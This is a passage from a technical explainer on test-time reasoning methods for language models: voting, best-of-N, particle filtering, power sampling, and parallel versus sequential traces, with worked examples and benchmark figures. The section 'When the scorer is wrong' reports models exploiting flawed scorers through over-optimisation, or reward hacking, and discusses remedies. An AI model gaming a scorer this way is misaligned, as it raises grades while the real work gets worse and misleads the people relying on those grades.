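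Published methods use other signals, such as agreement within a small batch of traces or a second model's estimate of difficulty. Wang, Zhang and Wang compared four of them with sampling the full number of traces at once, using Qwen3-4B. The adaptive methods mostly came within two points of the full vote's accuracy and nearly always used less peak memory, but they took longer in 27 of 28 tests. Modern software can generate 128 traces in parallel in only two or three times the time of one, so waiting for each batch before starting the next adds more time than it saves. The researchers' own method avoids the wait by predicting the number of traces from the model's internal vectors for the question. It took 40% to 79% of the usual time, with accuracy within a point of the full vote. However, the researchers were testing rivals to their own method. They also measured time and memory, so a user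 who pays by the token might prefer one of the others.

### Weighted votes

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole output. With PaLM on GSM8K, this gave 59.9% accuracy, far below the 74.4% of the plain vote and not much better than greedy decoding.

The likely reason is that this weighting counts the probabilities twice, since likely traces already appear more often in the sample. In the 17 × 24 example, the expected weights are 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.185 for 408 and 0.40² = 0.160 for 398, so 408's share falls from 60% to 54%. With real traces, the probabilities of whole outputs can differ by many orders of magnitude, and a single short or predictable trace can outweigh all the others. When Wang and colleagues used the average probability per token instead, accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as without weights. The averages were nearly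 equal for all the traces, so they did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

DeepConf (Fu et al., 2025) uses more refined measures of the model's confidence. In the comparison on Qwen3-4B, its accuracy ranged from 1.6 points below the plain vote to 0.3 above it. The version in that test also stops early, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence signal.

Weights can also come from a separate reward model that scores each trace. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that such a vote converges too, and that its limit over a benchmark is higher than the plain vote's if the reward model gives right solutions higher scores on average. On a single question with one rival answer, the right answer wins in the long run if

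$$p_{\text{right}} \times w_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}} \times w_{\text{wrong}}$$

where w is the average score of the traces that lead to each answer. If 408 has a probability of 0.40, its traces must score more than one and a half times as high as those for 398. Average scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would be enough, because 0.36 is more than 0.30, but a reward model only slightly better than chance would not change the winner.

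### When votes are worth counting

Voting only works if a program can detect when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues restricted the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Suppose the model in the example writes half of its right answers as "408" and half as "four hundred and eight", and the program treats these as different. Each form then has a probability of 0.30, and 398 wins with 0.40. For an essay or a long computer program, nearly every output is different and gets only one vote.

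Voting also helps only if the traces differ, so it adds nothing at temperature 0. Even at higher temperatures, traces vary less if the model can see its earlier attempts. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from the 2025 AIME repeatedly, either independently or with previous solutions in the prompt. Solutions written in sequence were more alike, and voting over them brought no gain. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B gave the same faulty argument twice in a row and answered 147 both times; the correct answer was 735.

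Finally, wrong answers must not agree with each other too often. If the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and two wrong ones have 0.30 each, the vote converges to the right answer as traces are added, but if a single wrong answer has the whole 0.60, the vote converges to that one. With only three traces and random tie-breaking, the right answer wins 42% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that with three or more options, the way errors divide among the wrong answers affects the result both for small numbers of traces and in the limit. Wang and colleagues supposed that different sound arguments would lead to the same answer while mistakes would lead to different ones. This is often true of arithmetic slips, but less so when a question invites a particular misunderstanding.

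More traces from the same model rarely correct such an error. Ma and Zhang sampled eight further traces after each vote and changed the answer only if at least five of them agreed on a different one, which seldom happened. When the original vote was wrong, the new traces usually did not agree on any answer, so on many of these questions the model had no well-supported answer.

They had more success when they asked the model to write eight programs to compute the answer and ran those programs. With the same threshold of five, the programs corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 cases and made 0.7 right ones wrong. With a threshold of six, they corrected 2.6 and made none wrong. Traces from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 per 100. But combining them with the weaker model's 16 traces never clearly beat a plain vote over the stronger model's eight, so the weaker model's traces were unnecessary.

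## Searching over traces with a scorer

When most traces reach the same wrong answer, voting returns that answer even if a few traces are right. A *scorer*, a program or model that grades traces, can pick out the right ones if its grades are reliable. According to *Why We Think*, methods that collect traces in parallel or search over them "can be seen as sampling from the posterior" p(z|x,y). This can't be literally true for a new question, because y isn't known yet. The latent-space method in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It samples its reasoning from a posterior given y during training, but from the prior when it answers.

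### What stands in for the answer

The condition has to be something a program can check without knowing y, such as that the scorer accepts the trace. In this section a trace z includes the answer it ends with, and a(x,z) is the probability that the scorer accepts it. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(z \mid x, \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, a(x,z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid x)\, a(x,z')}$$

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target, the model's own probability times a reward. If the reward is 1 for correct solutions and 0 otherwise, the target is the posterior given that the trace is correct. This is as close as a method can get to the claim in *Why We Think* without knowing y, and it requires a scorer that makes no mistakes.

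Suppose an imperfect scorer grades the three traces for 17 × 24:

| Trace | Answer | Prior | Acceptance | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.48 |
| B | 408 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.34 |
| C | 398 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.18 |

The right answer now has a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.60. A perfect scorer would raise it to 1.

Many scorers output a grade r on an arbitrary scale instead of a probability. The usual target is then proportional to p(z|x) multiplied by e^(r/β), which is the same as the target above if r/β is the logarithm of the acceptance probability. The user chooses β, so "the posterior" for such a scorer depends partly on that choice. A small β puts nearly all the probability on the traces with the highest grades, while a large β keeps the target close to the prior.

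### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

*Rejection sampling* draws a trace from the model, accepts it with probability a(x,z), and repeats until it accepts one. The accepted traces follow the target exactly. The average number of draws is one divided by the sum of the products. In the example, that is 1/0.66, or about 1.5. If the checker is exact and a trace is correct with probability p, the average is 1/p.

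A checker can be exact without being given the answer. For 17 × 24, a program can divide the proposed answer by 17 and accept it if the result is 24. This checks only the final answer, not the steps leading to it.

*Best-of-N* draws N traces and keeps the one with the highest grade. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that it returns a particular trace:

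$$p_N(z) = F(z)^N - F^{-}(z)^N$$

F(z) is the probability that a single draw gets a grade no higher than z's, and F⁻(z) is the probability that it gets a lower grade. The formula assumes that no two traces have the same grade.

If the scorer grades A above B and B above C, best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.82, B with probability 0.65⁴ − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.15, and C with probability 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.03. With 16 draws, the probability of A rises to 0.999. A and B are equally correct, so posterior sampling with a perfect scorer would return B 42% of the time. Best-of-N is therefore not posterior sampling in general. As N grows, it returns the trace with the highest grade, however improbable that trace was under the model.

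The exception is a checker with only two grades, right and wrong. With such a checker, best-of-N with random tie-breaking is the same as rejection sampling with a limit of N draws. It returns a sample from the posterior with probability pass@N, and a wrong trace otherwise.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far best-of-N moves away from the model's own distribution. It is the average of log(p_N(z)/p(z|x)) over the traces that best-of-N returns, and it is 0 if the two distributions are the same. Beirami and colleagues show that log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers give as its value, is only an upper bound. For best-of-4 in the example, the bound is 0.64 and the true value is 0.56. With 100 draws the bound is 3.6, but the true value can't exceed log(1/0.35) ≈ 1.05, which it approaches as best-of-N comes to return A almost every time. The bound is nearly exact when the N draws are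 very unlikely to repeat a trace, as is normal for long traces.

The bound grows slowly, by about 0.7 each time N doubles, so it is only about 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Each extra draw also helps less. Beirami and colleagues prove that the chosen trace outscores a fresh one with probability at most N/(N + 1), which is 0.9 for nine draws and 0.99 for 99.

### Particle methods

Rejection sampling and best-of-N finish every trace before grading it, even if the second line contains an obvious mistake. *Sequential Monte Carlo*, or *particle filtering*, keeps N unfinished traces, called *particles*, and grades them as they grow. In each round, the model adds a step to every particle, the scorer assigns each particle a weight, and the program draws N particles with replacement in proportion to their weights.

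For this to work perfectly, a partial trace's score would have to be the probability that the model will reach an accepted trace from there. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, so practical methods use an approximation, as *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) points out. The approximation usually comes from a *process reward model*, a model trained to grade individual steps.

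Here is one round with four particles, after each has written its second line. The scorer gave all four 0.5 after the first line. Particles 3 and 4 have written the false product from trace C.

| Particle | Text so far | Score now | Weight | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 2 | 10 × 24 = 240; 7 × 24 = 168 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 35% |
| 3 | 20 × 24 = 480; 3 × 24 = 82 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10% |
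| 4 | 20 × 24 = 480; 3 × 24 = 82 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10% |

The weight is the new score divided by the old one. Without the division, the method would count the old score twice, because that score already affected which particles survived the previous round. The four draws might yield two copies of particle 1 and one each of 2 and 3. The model then writes a third line for each copy separately, so the two copies of particle 1 can diverge. At least one particle with the false product survives this round 59% of the time. Continuing a false trace wastes computation, but the same random sampling can keep a good trace that the scorer wrongly marked down.

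*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on mathematics problems. The paper defines its target as the posterior given that the scorer accepts every step, but its published algorithm puts the scores through the same exponential formula that turns token scores into probabilities. The algorithm therefore samples only roughly from that posterior. With the scores in the table, each of the two bad particles would have an 18% chance per draw instead of 10%.

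They compared it with best-of-N and with DVTS, which splits its budget among several independent beam searches. The table shows percent accuracy on 500 MATH problems for one greedy trace and for a budget of 64.

| Model | Greedy | Best-of-N | DVTS | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
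| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The particle method did best with every model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it needed a budget of only 8 to match DVTS with 128. It also came first on the 2024 AIME, but it led DVTS by only one or two of the 30 problems.

The comparison favours particles in some ways. The budget includes the traces but not the scorer's computation. The scorer has 7 billion parameters and must run after every step, whereas best-of-N needs it only once per trace. It is much larger than the 1-billion-parameter Llama it guides. The researchers also chose the scorer, and how to combine its grades, after trying several options on 100 of the 500 test problems.

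Golowich and colleagues asked how closely a particle method approaches its target. They measured the error as the largest difference between the probabilities that the method and the target give to any event, and proved that with N particles it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\, (C_{\chi^2} + 1)}{N}}$$

H is the number of steps. C_act limits how much more likely any next step can be under the target than under the model alone, and C_χ² measures the scorer's inaccuracy on partial traces. For ten steps, C_act = 2 and a perfect scorer, 20,000 particles guarantee an error below 0.1. Fewer may be enough, since this is an upper bound. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) gives 100 to 100,000 as the usual number of particles in other fields. Experiments with language models often use 32 or 64, so the guarantee that the method converges as N grows has little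 relevance to them.

Even with a perfect scorer, the standard method needs a number of particles that grows at least with the square root of H. This is a fault of the method, because a single particle would be enough if it chose each step in proportion to the model's probability times the score. Golowich and colleagues fix this by adding a rejection test at every step. They also prove that, with an imperfect scorer, any method that doesn't look ahead needs more particles as traces get longer, even if the scores are always within a constant factor of the correct values.

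Their experiments are the most direct test of whether posterior sampling explains the gains. In an artificial task, where the target was the same model's output under a different prompt, the quantities in the bound predicted the sampling error well. With each method run 100 times per problem, 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most of the 500 MATH problems. But scorers that were closer to the ideal on partial traces didn't produce more right answers, and those further from it often did better. A particle method can evidently find more right answers without sampling more faithfully from the posterior.

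### Beam search and tree search

*Beam search* also grows several partial traces at once, but it keeps the highest-scoring ones instead of drawing at random. In the example, a beam of two would always keep particles 1 and 2. *Why We Think* describes an intermediate method called REBASE, which uses the scores to set how many continuations each partial trace gets.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) has the model write several possible next steps, evaluates them and explores the promising ones, backtracking if a branch fails. *Monte Carlo tree search*, also used in the Go program AlphaGo, builds a tree of partial traces. It repeatedly follows branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, adds a new partial trace, estimates that trace's value and updates the average values of the branches it followed.

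All three look for a trace with a high score, and the only randomness comes from the steps the model proposes. Their output distribution isn't designed to match a stated target. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) observes that most such algorithms try to maximise a reward as if they had exact access to it, so they don't allow for errors in the scorer.

Puri and colleagues argue that sampling is safer than maximising because a small error in an approximate scorer can change which trace scores highest, while the bulk of the distribution changes much less. The two methods can also give different answers when some traces have more wordings than others. In the example, suppose A and B each come in five equally likely wordings and C in only one. With the same acceptance probabilities as before, each wording of A has a product of 0.07 × 0.9 = 0.063, and C has 0.12. A perfect search for the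 highest product would return C and the wrong answer, while sampling still gives 408 a probability of 0.82. A search that ignored the prior and maximised only the acceptance probability would find A or B, both of which lead to 408.

DeepSeek tried step-level scorers (process reward models) and tree search while developing R1, and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports three problems with the scorers. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a given step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive in large numbers. Finally, a model trained against such a scorer learns to exploit it, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process.

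For tree search, DeepSeek had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched for answers with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the results. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, whereas each chess position allows a limited number of moves. DeepSeek therefore limited how far each branch could extend, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. Every step of the search also depended on the value model, and training one that could judge fine-grained steps proved difficult.

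These failures concern training. DeepSeek accepts that a step-level scorer can rank finished answers or guide a search well, and that tree search can improve answers when it has a good value model. Its experience also doesn't rule out tree search in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) later used it there with steps of 256 tokens, which best balanced coverage, stability and compute use among the lengths it tried.

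### Sharpening the model's own distribution

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed power sampling to improve reasoning without a separate scorer. With the paper's choice of power, α = 4, a trace's probability is proportional to p(z|x) × p(z|x)³. This has the same form as the target above, with the cube of the model's own probability serving as the score. Rejection sampling would be infeasible because it would accept a drawn trace with probability p(z|x)³, so a trace with a probability of one in a million would be accepted only once in every 10¹⁸ times it was drawn.

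Lowering the temperature to 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α, but this gives a different distribution from power sampling. Suppose a trace can begin with line P, with probability 0.40, or line Q, with probability 0.60. P has only one continuation, and Q has three equally likely ones. With α = 2, power sampling gives P a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and Q a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so it chooses P 57% of the time. A temperature of 1/2 gives P a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and Q a weight of 0.60² = 0.36, so it chooses P only 31% of the time. Low temperature squares the total probability of Q's continuations, while power sampling squares the probability of each complete trace before adding them up. Power sampling therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable trace over an opening that leads to several less probable ones.

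To sample approximately from this distribution, Karan and Du use the *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. The program then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. If q(new|old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old, the program accepts the change with a probability of

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(\text{new})^{\alpha}\; q(\text{old} \mid \text{new})}{p(\text{old})^{\alpha}\; q(\text{new} \mid \text{old})}\right)$$

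The unknown sum over all traces cancels out of this ratio. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. The table compares accuracy in percent with that of the same models after reinforcement learning on MATH training problems.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
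| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH. The 60-point lead over reinforcement learning on the last line is weak evidence for power sampling, because that training had made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming. Power sampling also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH, and the comparison doesn't show how well voting would have done with as many tokens.

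Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that choosing positions at random wastes computation, because the next token is nearly certain at most of them. They concentrate the rewriting where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the rewriting with particles. It ran 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

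The gains may not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the original sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 30 problems from 2025, the sampler scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. On 90 earlier problems, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. The share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is very probable under a language model, so a method that rewards probability can easily favour it. Power sampling helps only if a model's more probable traces are more often correct, which is not the case in the 17 × 24 example.

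### When the scorer is wrong

Any scorer except an exact checker gives high grades to some wrong traces. The harder a method selects for high grades, the more often it returns such a trace. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

Suppose 60% of a model's traces are right and get a good grade, and 39% are wrong and get a bad one. The remaining 1% are wrong but contain something that earns them the highest grade of all. Best-of-N returns a right trace if none of the N traces is from the 1% and at least one is right, which has a probability of 0.99ᴺ − 0.39ᴺ:

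| N | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Sampling from the posterior with the same scorer would do much less damage, which is the best practical argument for treating search as sampling. If the acceptance probabilities are 0.9 for the right traces, 0.05 for the bad ones and 1 for the misleading ones, the accepted traces are right 0.54/(0.54 + 0.0195 + 0.01) ≈ 95% of the time, and a larger budget doesn't change this. The misleading traces stay rare because they are rare under the prior and their acceptance probability is at most 1/0.9 times that of the right ones.

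The protection is weaker if the target multiplies the scores of all the steps, as Puri and colleagues' does. Scoring 1 instead of 0.9 at each of 20 steps raises the product by a factor of about 8, and the share of right answers falls to about 88%.

Real scorers produce the same rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this pattern for best-of-N on GSM8K. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a perfect scorer with deliberately flawed ones, but on simulated robot actions rather than reasoning traces. Over all 60 cases, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with the perfect scorer and to 47.0% with the flawed ones, so flawed scores reduced the average benefit but didn't reverse it. In one group of tasks, which the researchers selected because the effect was stronger there, safe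 completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75.

Training against a scorer carries the same risk. In one run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the flawed scorer's final grade was 0.94, while the true reward had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. DeepSeek saw grades from its helpfulness reward model rise during training while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming.

The simplest remedy is to stop at a moderate N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value theory to work out when accuracy keeps rising with N and when it eventually falls. On datasets where accuracy fell, its early-stopping rule beat standard best-of-N with less computation. The rule brought no gain where accuracy kept rising.

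Another approach is to distrust high grades for unusual traces. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's predictions are worse for unusual responses, and the method lowers their grades accordingly. With this change, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as N grew. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a different pessimistic rule, which *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises for also discarding good answers that are only slightly unusual.

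Adding a filter doesn't necessarily help. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that discard responses a safety scorer rejects, then return the highest-graded response that remains. Some unsafe responses pass the filter by mistake, and choosing the highest grade can make them more common among the results. Combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, according to earlier work cited in *Whether or Where?* (2026). That paper proposes auditing a scorer's highest grades before deployment, because those grades decide best-of-N when N is large. The audit requires an independent way to tell which of the top-graded answers are right.

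## One long trace or many parallel ones

Suppose a user sets a limit of 32,000 tokens for one question. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could generate a single trace of that length or 16 separate traces of 2,000 tokens. Either option takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, by the rule of 2 operations per active parameter per token. The single trace can reach a serial depth of 61 × 32,000, or about 2 million layers, while each short trace can reach only 122,000. But the short traces give the model 16 separate chances to start well.

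One 32,000-token trace and sixteen 2,000-token traces contain the same number of tokens, but attention compares about 512 million pairs of tokens (32,000²/2) for the long trace and 32 million (16 × 2,000²/2) for the short ones. The long trace also takes more time, because the model can generate the short ones simultaneously.

### Two problems that call for opposite choices

In Lee's test of people swapping rooms, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote about 28 tokens per swap on lists of 1,000 swaps. At that rate, one trace of 32,000 tokens is enough for the whole list. If the same tokens are split into 16 parallel traces of 2,000 each, every trace starts from the first swap and gets through only about 70. The model then has to guess the effect of the other 930 in each trace, so a vote over the traces only counts guesses.

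*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which DeepSeek-R1 had to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10, using each number once. The model tried to get a 4 from 9, 9 and 10, then tried 10 × (9 − 6) − 9, which is 21, and several other combinations before it found 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. None of the failed attempts contributed to this three-operation solution. A trace that happened to begin with 9 × 10 ÷ 6 would finish almost at once.

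On a harder problem of this kind, a 2,000-token trace might start with a workable idea 10% of the time and otherwise fail. The probability that at least one of 16 separate traces succeeds is then 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%. A single 32,000-token trace that keeps its first idea succeeds 10% of the time. If it drops a failed idea every 2,000 tokens and picks a new one as freely as at the start, it also reaches 81%. If it does so only one time in five and otherwise reworks the old idea, it reaches 34%. The long trace is worse here only to the extent that the model fails to switch ideas. Reaching 81% with separate traces also requires a reliable scorer to pick out a correct one, since on average fewer than two of the 16 are right.

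*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, for almost all the models tested, choosing the shortest of several traces for the same question raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 points over a random choice. Choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found several AIME problems on which R1's accuracy rose with trace length, peaked and then fell. But we can't conclude from these correlations that a smaller token limit would have helped, because the model determines the length of each trace, and a trace may be long because its early ideas failed, as in the puzzle.

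### A maze that short traces can't cross

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task on which long traces have a provable advantage. The model gets a list, in random order, of connections between numbered points, which form two separate but identical networks. It also gets a starting point s and two targets, one in each network, and has to name the target that is reachable from s.

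In the simplest version, each network is a single path of L connections, with s at one end and the targets at far ends. Each *query* reveals the neighbours of one point. Walking along the path from s answers the question in L − 1 queries. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, any method is right exactly half the time, because the stretches it explores are too short to connect s to either target.

This version doesn't show whether extra length helps once a trace is long enough to cover the shortest route. The *bridge graph*, designed to address this question, is a chain of d sections with two routes through each, one of length l and one of length 2l. A search can query only points it has already found, and it can't tell at a junction which route is shorter. Choosing at random gives an average length of 1.5l per section. A search might pick the shorter route every time over a few sections, but hardly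 ever over hundreds.

For any δ between 0 and 1, a search with at most (1 − δ) × 1.5 ld queries is right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + e^{-\frac{3}{4}\delta^2 d}$$

while (1 + δ) × 2ld queries are enough to succeed with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−δ²d/2). Take 400 sections with routes of 10 and 20 connections, and δ = 0.2. The shortest way through is 4,000 connections long. With 4,800 queries, a search is right at most 50.0006% of the time, and with 9,600 it is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each short search had exactly that tiny advantage over chance, a majority vote would need more than a billion of them to be right two-thirds of the time. This is the sense in which a long trace can be worth exponentially many short ones.

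The exponential gap holds for this model of search, which Mirtaheri and colleagues offer as a simplified picture of how a transformer explores a graph. Their theorem about transformers themselves is weaker. It compares one trace, whose length can grow as a power of the number of points n, with a vote over many traces of constant length. The long trace can solve the problem, but the vote does no better than chance on large graphs, even if the number of traces grows as any fixed power of n. This is because generating the short traces and counting the votes both stay within TC0, and so does the combined procedure. The proof assumes that some problems solvable with very little memory are outside TC0.

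The researchers also tested two other models. They used a scorer to choose among traces from a small transformer trained on the task, and majority voting for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. For both models, there was a range of lengths in which slightly shorter traces required many more traces to compensate.

### When answering again loses to starting afresh

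Gu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. In the parallel condition, a model answered each problem 64 times independently, and the researchers took majority votes over samples of those answers. In the sequential condition, it answered eight times in a row, with either its last solution or all its earlier solutions in the prompt. For the same number of solutions, parallel sampling was more accurate with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the gap was smaller for Gemini. Asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix its mistakes. In some tests, the Qwen3 models became less accurate from round to round when they were asked to find and fix mistakes.

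They then tested three explanations. One was that parallel sampling does better because it takes a vote, but neither voting over the sequential answers nor choosing among them with an ideal judge closed the gap. Another was that long prompts confuse the model, so they put irrelevant code before programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems without the extra text and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it. The best of eight solutions passed 77.8% of the time with or without the extra text.

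The third explanation, that the model explores less when it can see its earlier answers, fits the evidence best. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when they were sampled in parallel and 0.96 to 0.97 when they were sampled in sequence. Its later traces were also much shorter, averaging under 2,000 tokens when all the earlier solutions were in the prompt. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same failing program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts. Some attention heads in Qwen3-14B copy patterns from earlier answers, both right and wrong.

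Better feedback removed much of sequential sampling's disadvantage. When the prompt included the errors from every test the program had to pass, including the normally hidden ones, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter distillation, but not for a distillation half that size.

The comparison gives both conditions the same number of solutions but not the same number of tokens. The later sequential traces are shorter, so the parallel condition used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. A fixed token budget would have allowed more sequential rounds, although more near-copies would probably have added little.

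"Sequential" also refers to different things in the two studies. Mirtaheri and colleagues compare traces too short to finish the task with one that is long enough. Gu and colleagues allowed every attempt to be long, with up to 32,000 tokens of context for the open models. Their prompts for later attempts included the earlier solutions but not the full reasoning behind them, so the model couldn't simply resume an unfinished line of thought. Extra length helps when a trace would otherwise stop partway through a necessary sequence of steps, but once traces are long enough to finish, a fresh attempt can help more than another revision.

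### Choosing the length of each trace

If a trace of length ℓ is right with probability p(ℓ), a budget of B tokens buys B/ℓ traces, and the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(\ell)\bigr)^{B/\ell}$$

With a perfect scorer, the best trace length ℓ maximises −log(1 − p(ℓ))/ℓ. Apart from rounding, this length doesn't depend on the budget. The table shows an invented example with 32,000 tokens.

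| Length of each trace | Number of traces | Chance that one trace is right | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 10% | 81% |
| 4,000 | 8 | 30% | 94% |
| 8,000 | 4 | 40% | 87% |
| 32,000 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The longest trace is the most accurate on its own but the second-worst use of the budget. Voting could change which option is best, because wrong answers that agree might outvote the correct one among the eight traces of 4,000 tokens.

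*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found, before reasoning models were common, that easier questions benefited most from revising one answer repeatedly, and harder ones from a mixture of revision and parallel attempts. An easy question often needs only a correction to a roughly right first attempt, while a hard one may need a different approach. The models it tested are outdated, and reasoning models now do much of their revising within a single trace.

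### When the traces become inputs

The alternative to voting is *aggregation*, in which a model reads the question and several traces, then writes a new trace and a new answer. With z₁ to z_N for the traces it reads and z* for the one it writes, the probability of an answer becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_N,\,z_*} \left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(z_i \mid x)\right] p(z_* \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_N)\; p(y \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_N, z_*)$$

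The earlier traces are still latent variables, but the model now conditions on them instead of only counting their answers. Aggregation also adds serial depth, because the new trace can build on results from all the others. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIRAL* that a majority vote is the special case in which a fixed rule replaces the new trace.

In the room-swap example, sixteen traces could each combine a different stretch of about 63 swaps into one rearrangement within 2,000 tokens, and a final trace could apply the 16 results in order. Something has to assign the stretches, because separate samples of the same prompt won't divide the list this way. Repeated squaring can't be divided this way.

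Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that aggregation beat both single answers and majority voting on four sets of competition problems, with Kimi K2 Thinking and two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. When they repeated the process for several rounds with the two smaller models, accuracy never rose above the pass@4 of the initial traces. They conclude that the models could pick out or repair good solutions but couldn't build a right answer from wrong ones.

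### Training traces to be useful together

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each trace for its own answer, which encourages the model to write the most reliable kind of trace every time. An aggregator then receives several versions of the same attempt. *ParaGator*, proposed by Aggarwal and colleagues, trains one model both to write the initial traces and to aggregate them. It rewards a group of k initial traces if any of them is right, but rewards the aggregated trace only if its own answer is right.

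Suppose the model writes four traces, one of them right, and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain the right trace, so the average reward is 0.5. Every pair that includes the right trace succeeds, so its credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each wrong trace is in three pairs, one of which succeeds, so its credit is 1/3 − 0.5 ≈ −0.17. If two of the four traces are right, five of the six pairs succeed, and the credit for each right trace falls to 1 − 5/6 ≈ 0.17. Training therefore reinforces a right trace far more when right traces are rare.

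The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base in several ways and averaged the results over four sets of competition problems, in percent:

| Training | Initial traces, pass@1 | Initial traces, pass@4 | After three rounds of aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| Single traces only | 24.9 | 33.6 | 28.1 |
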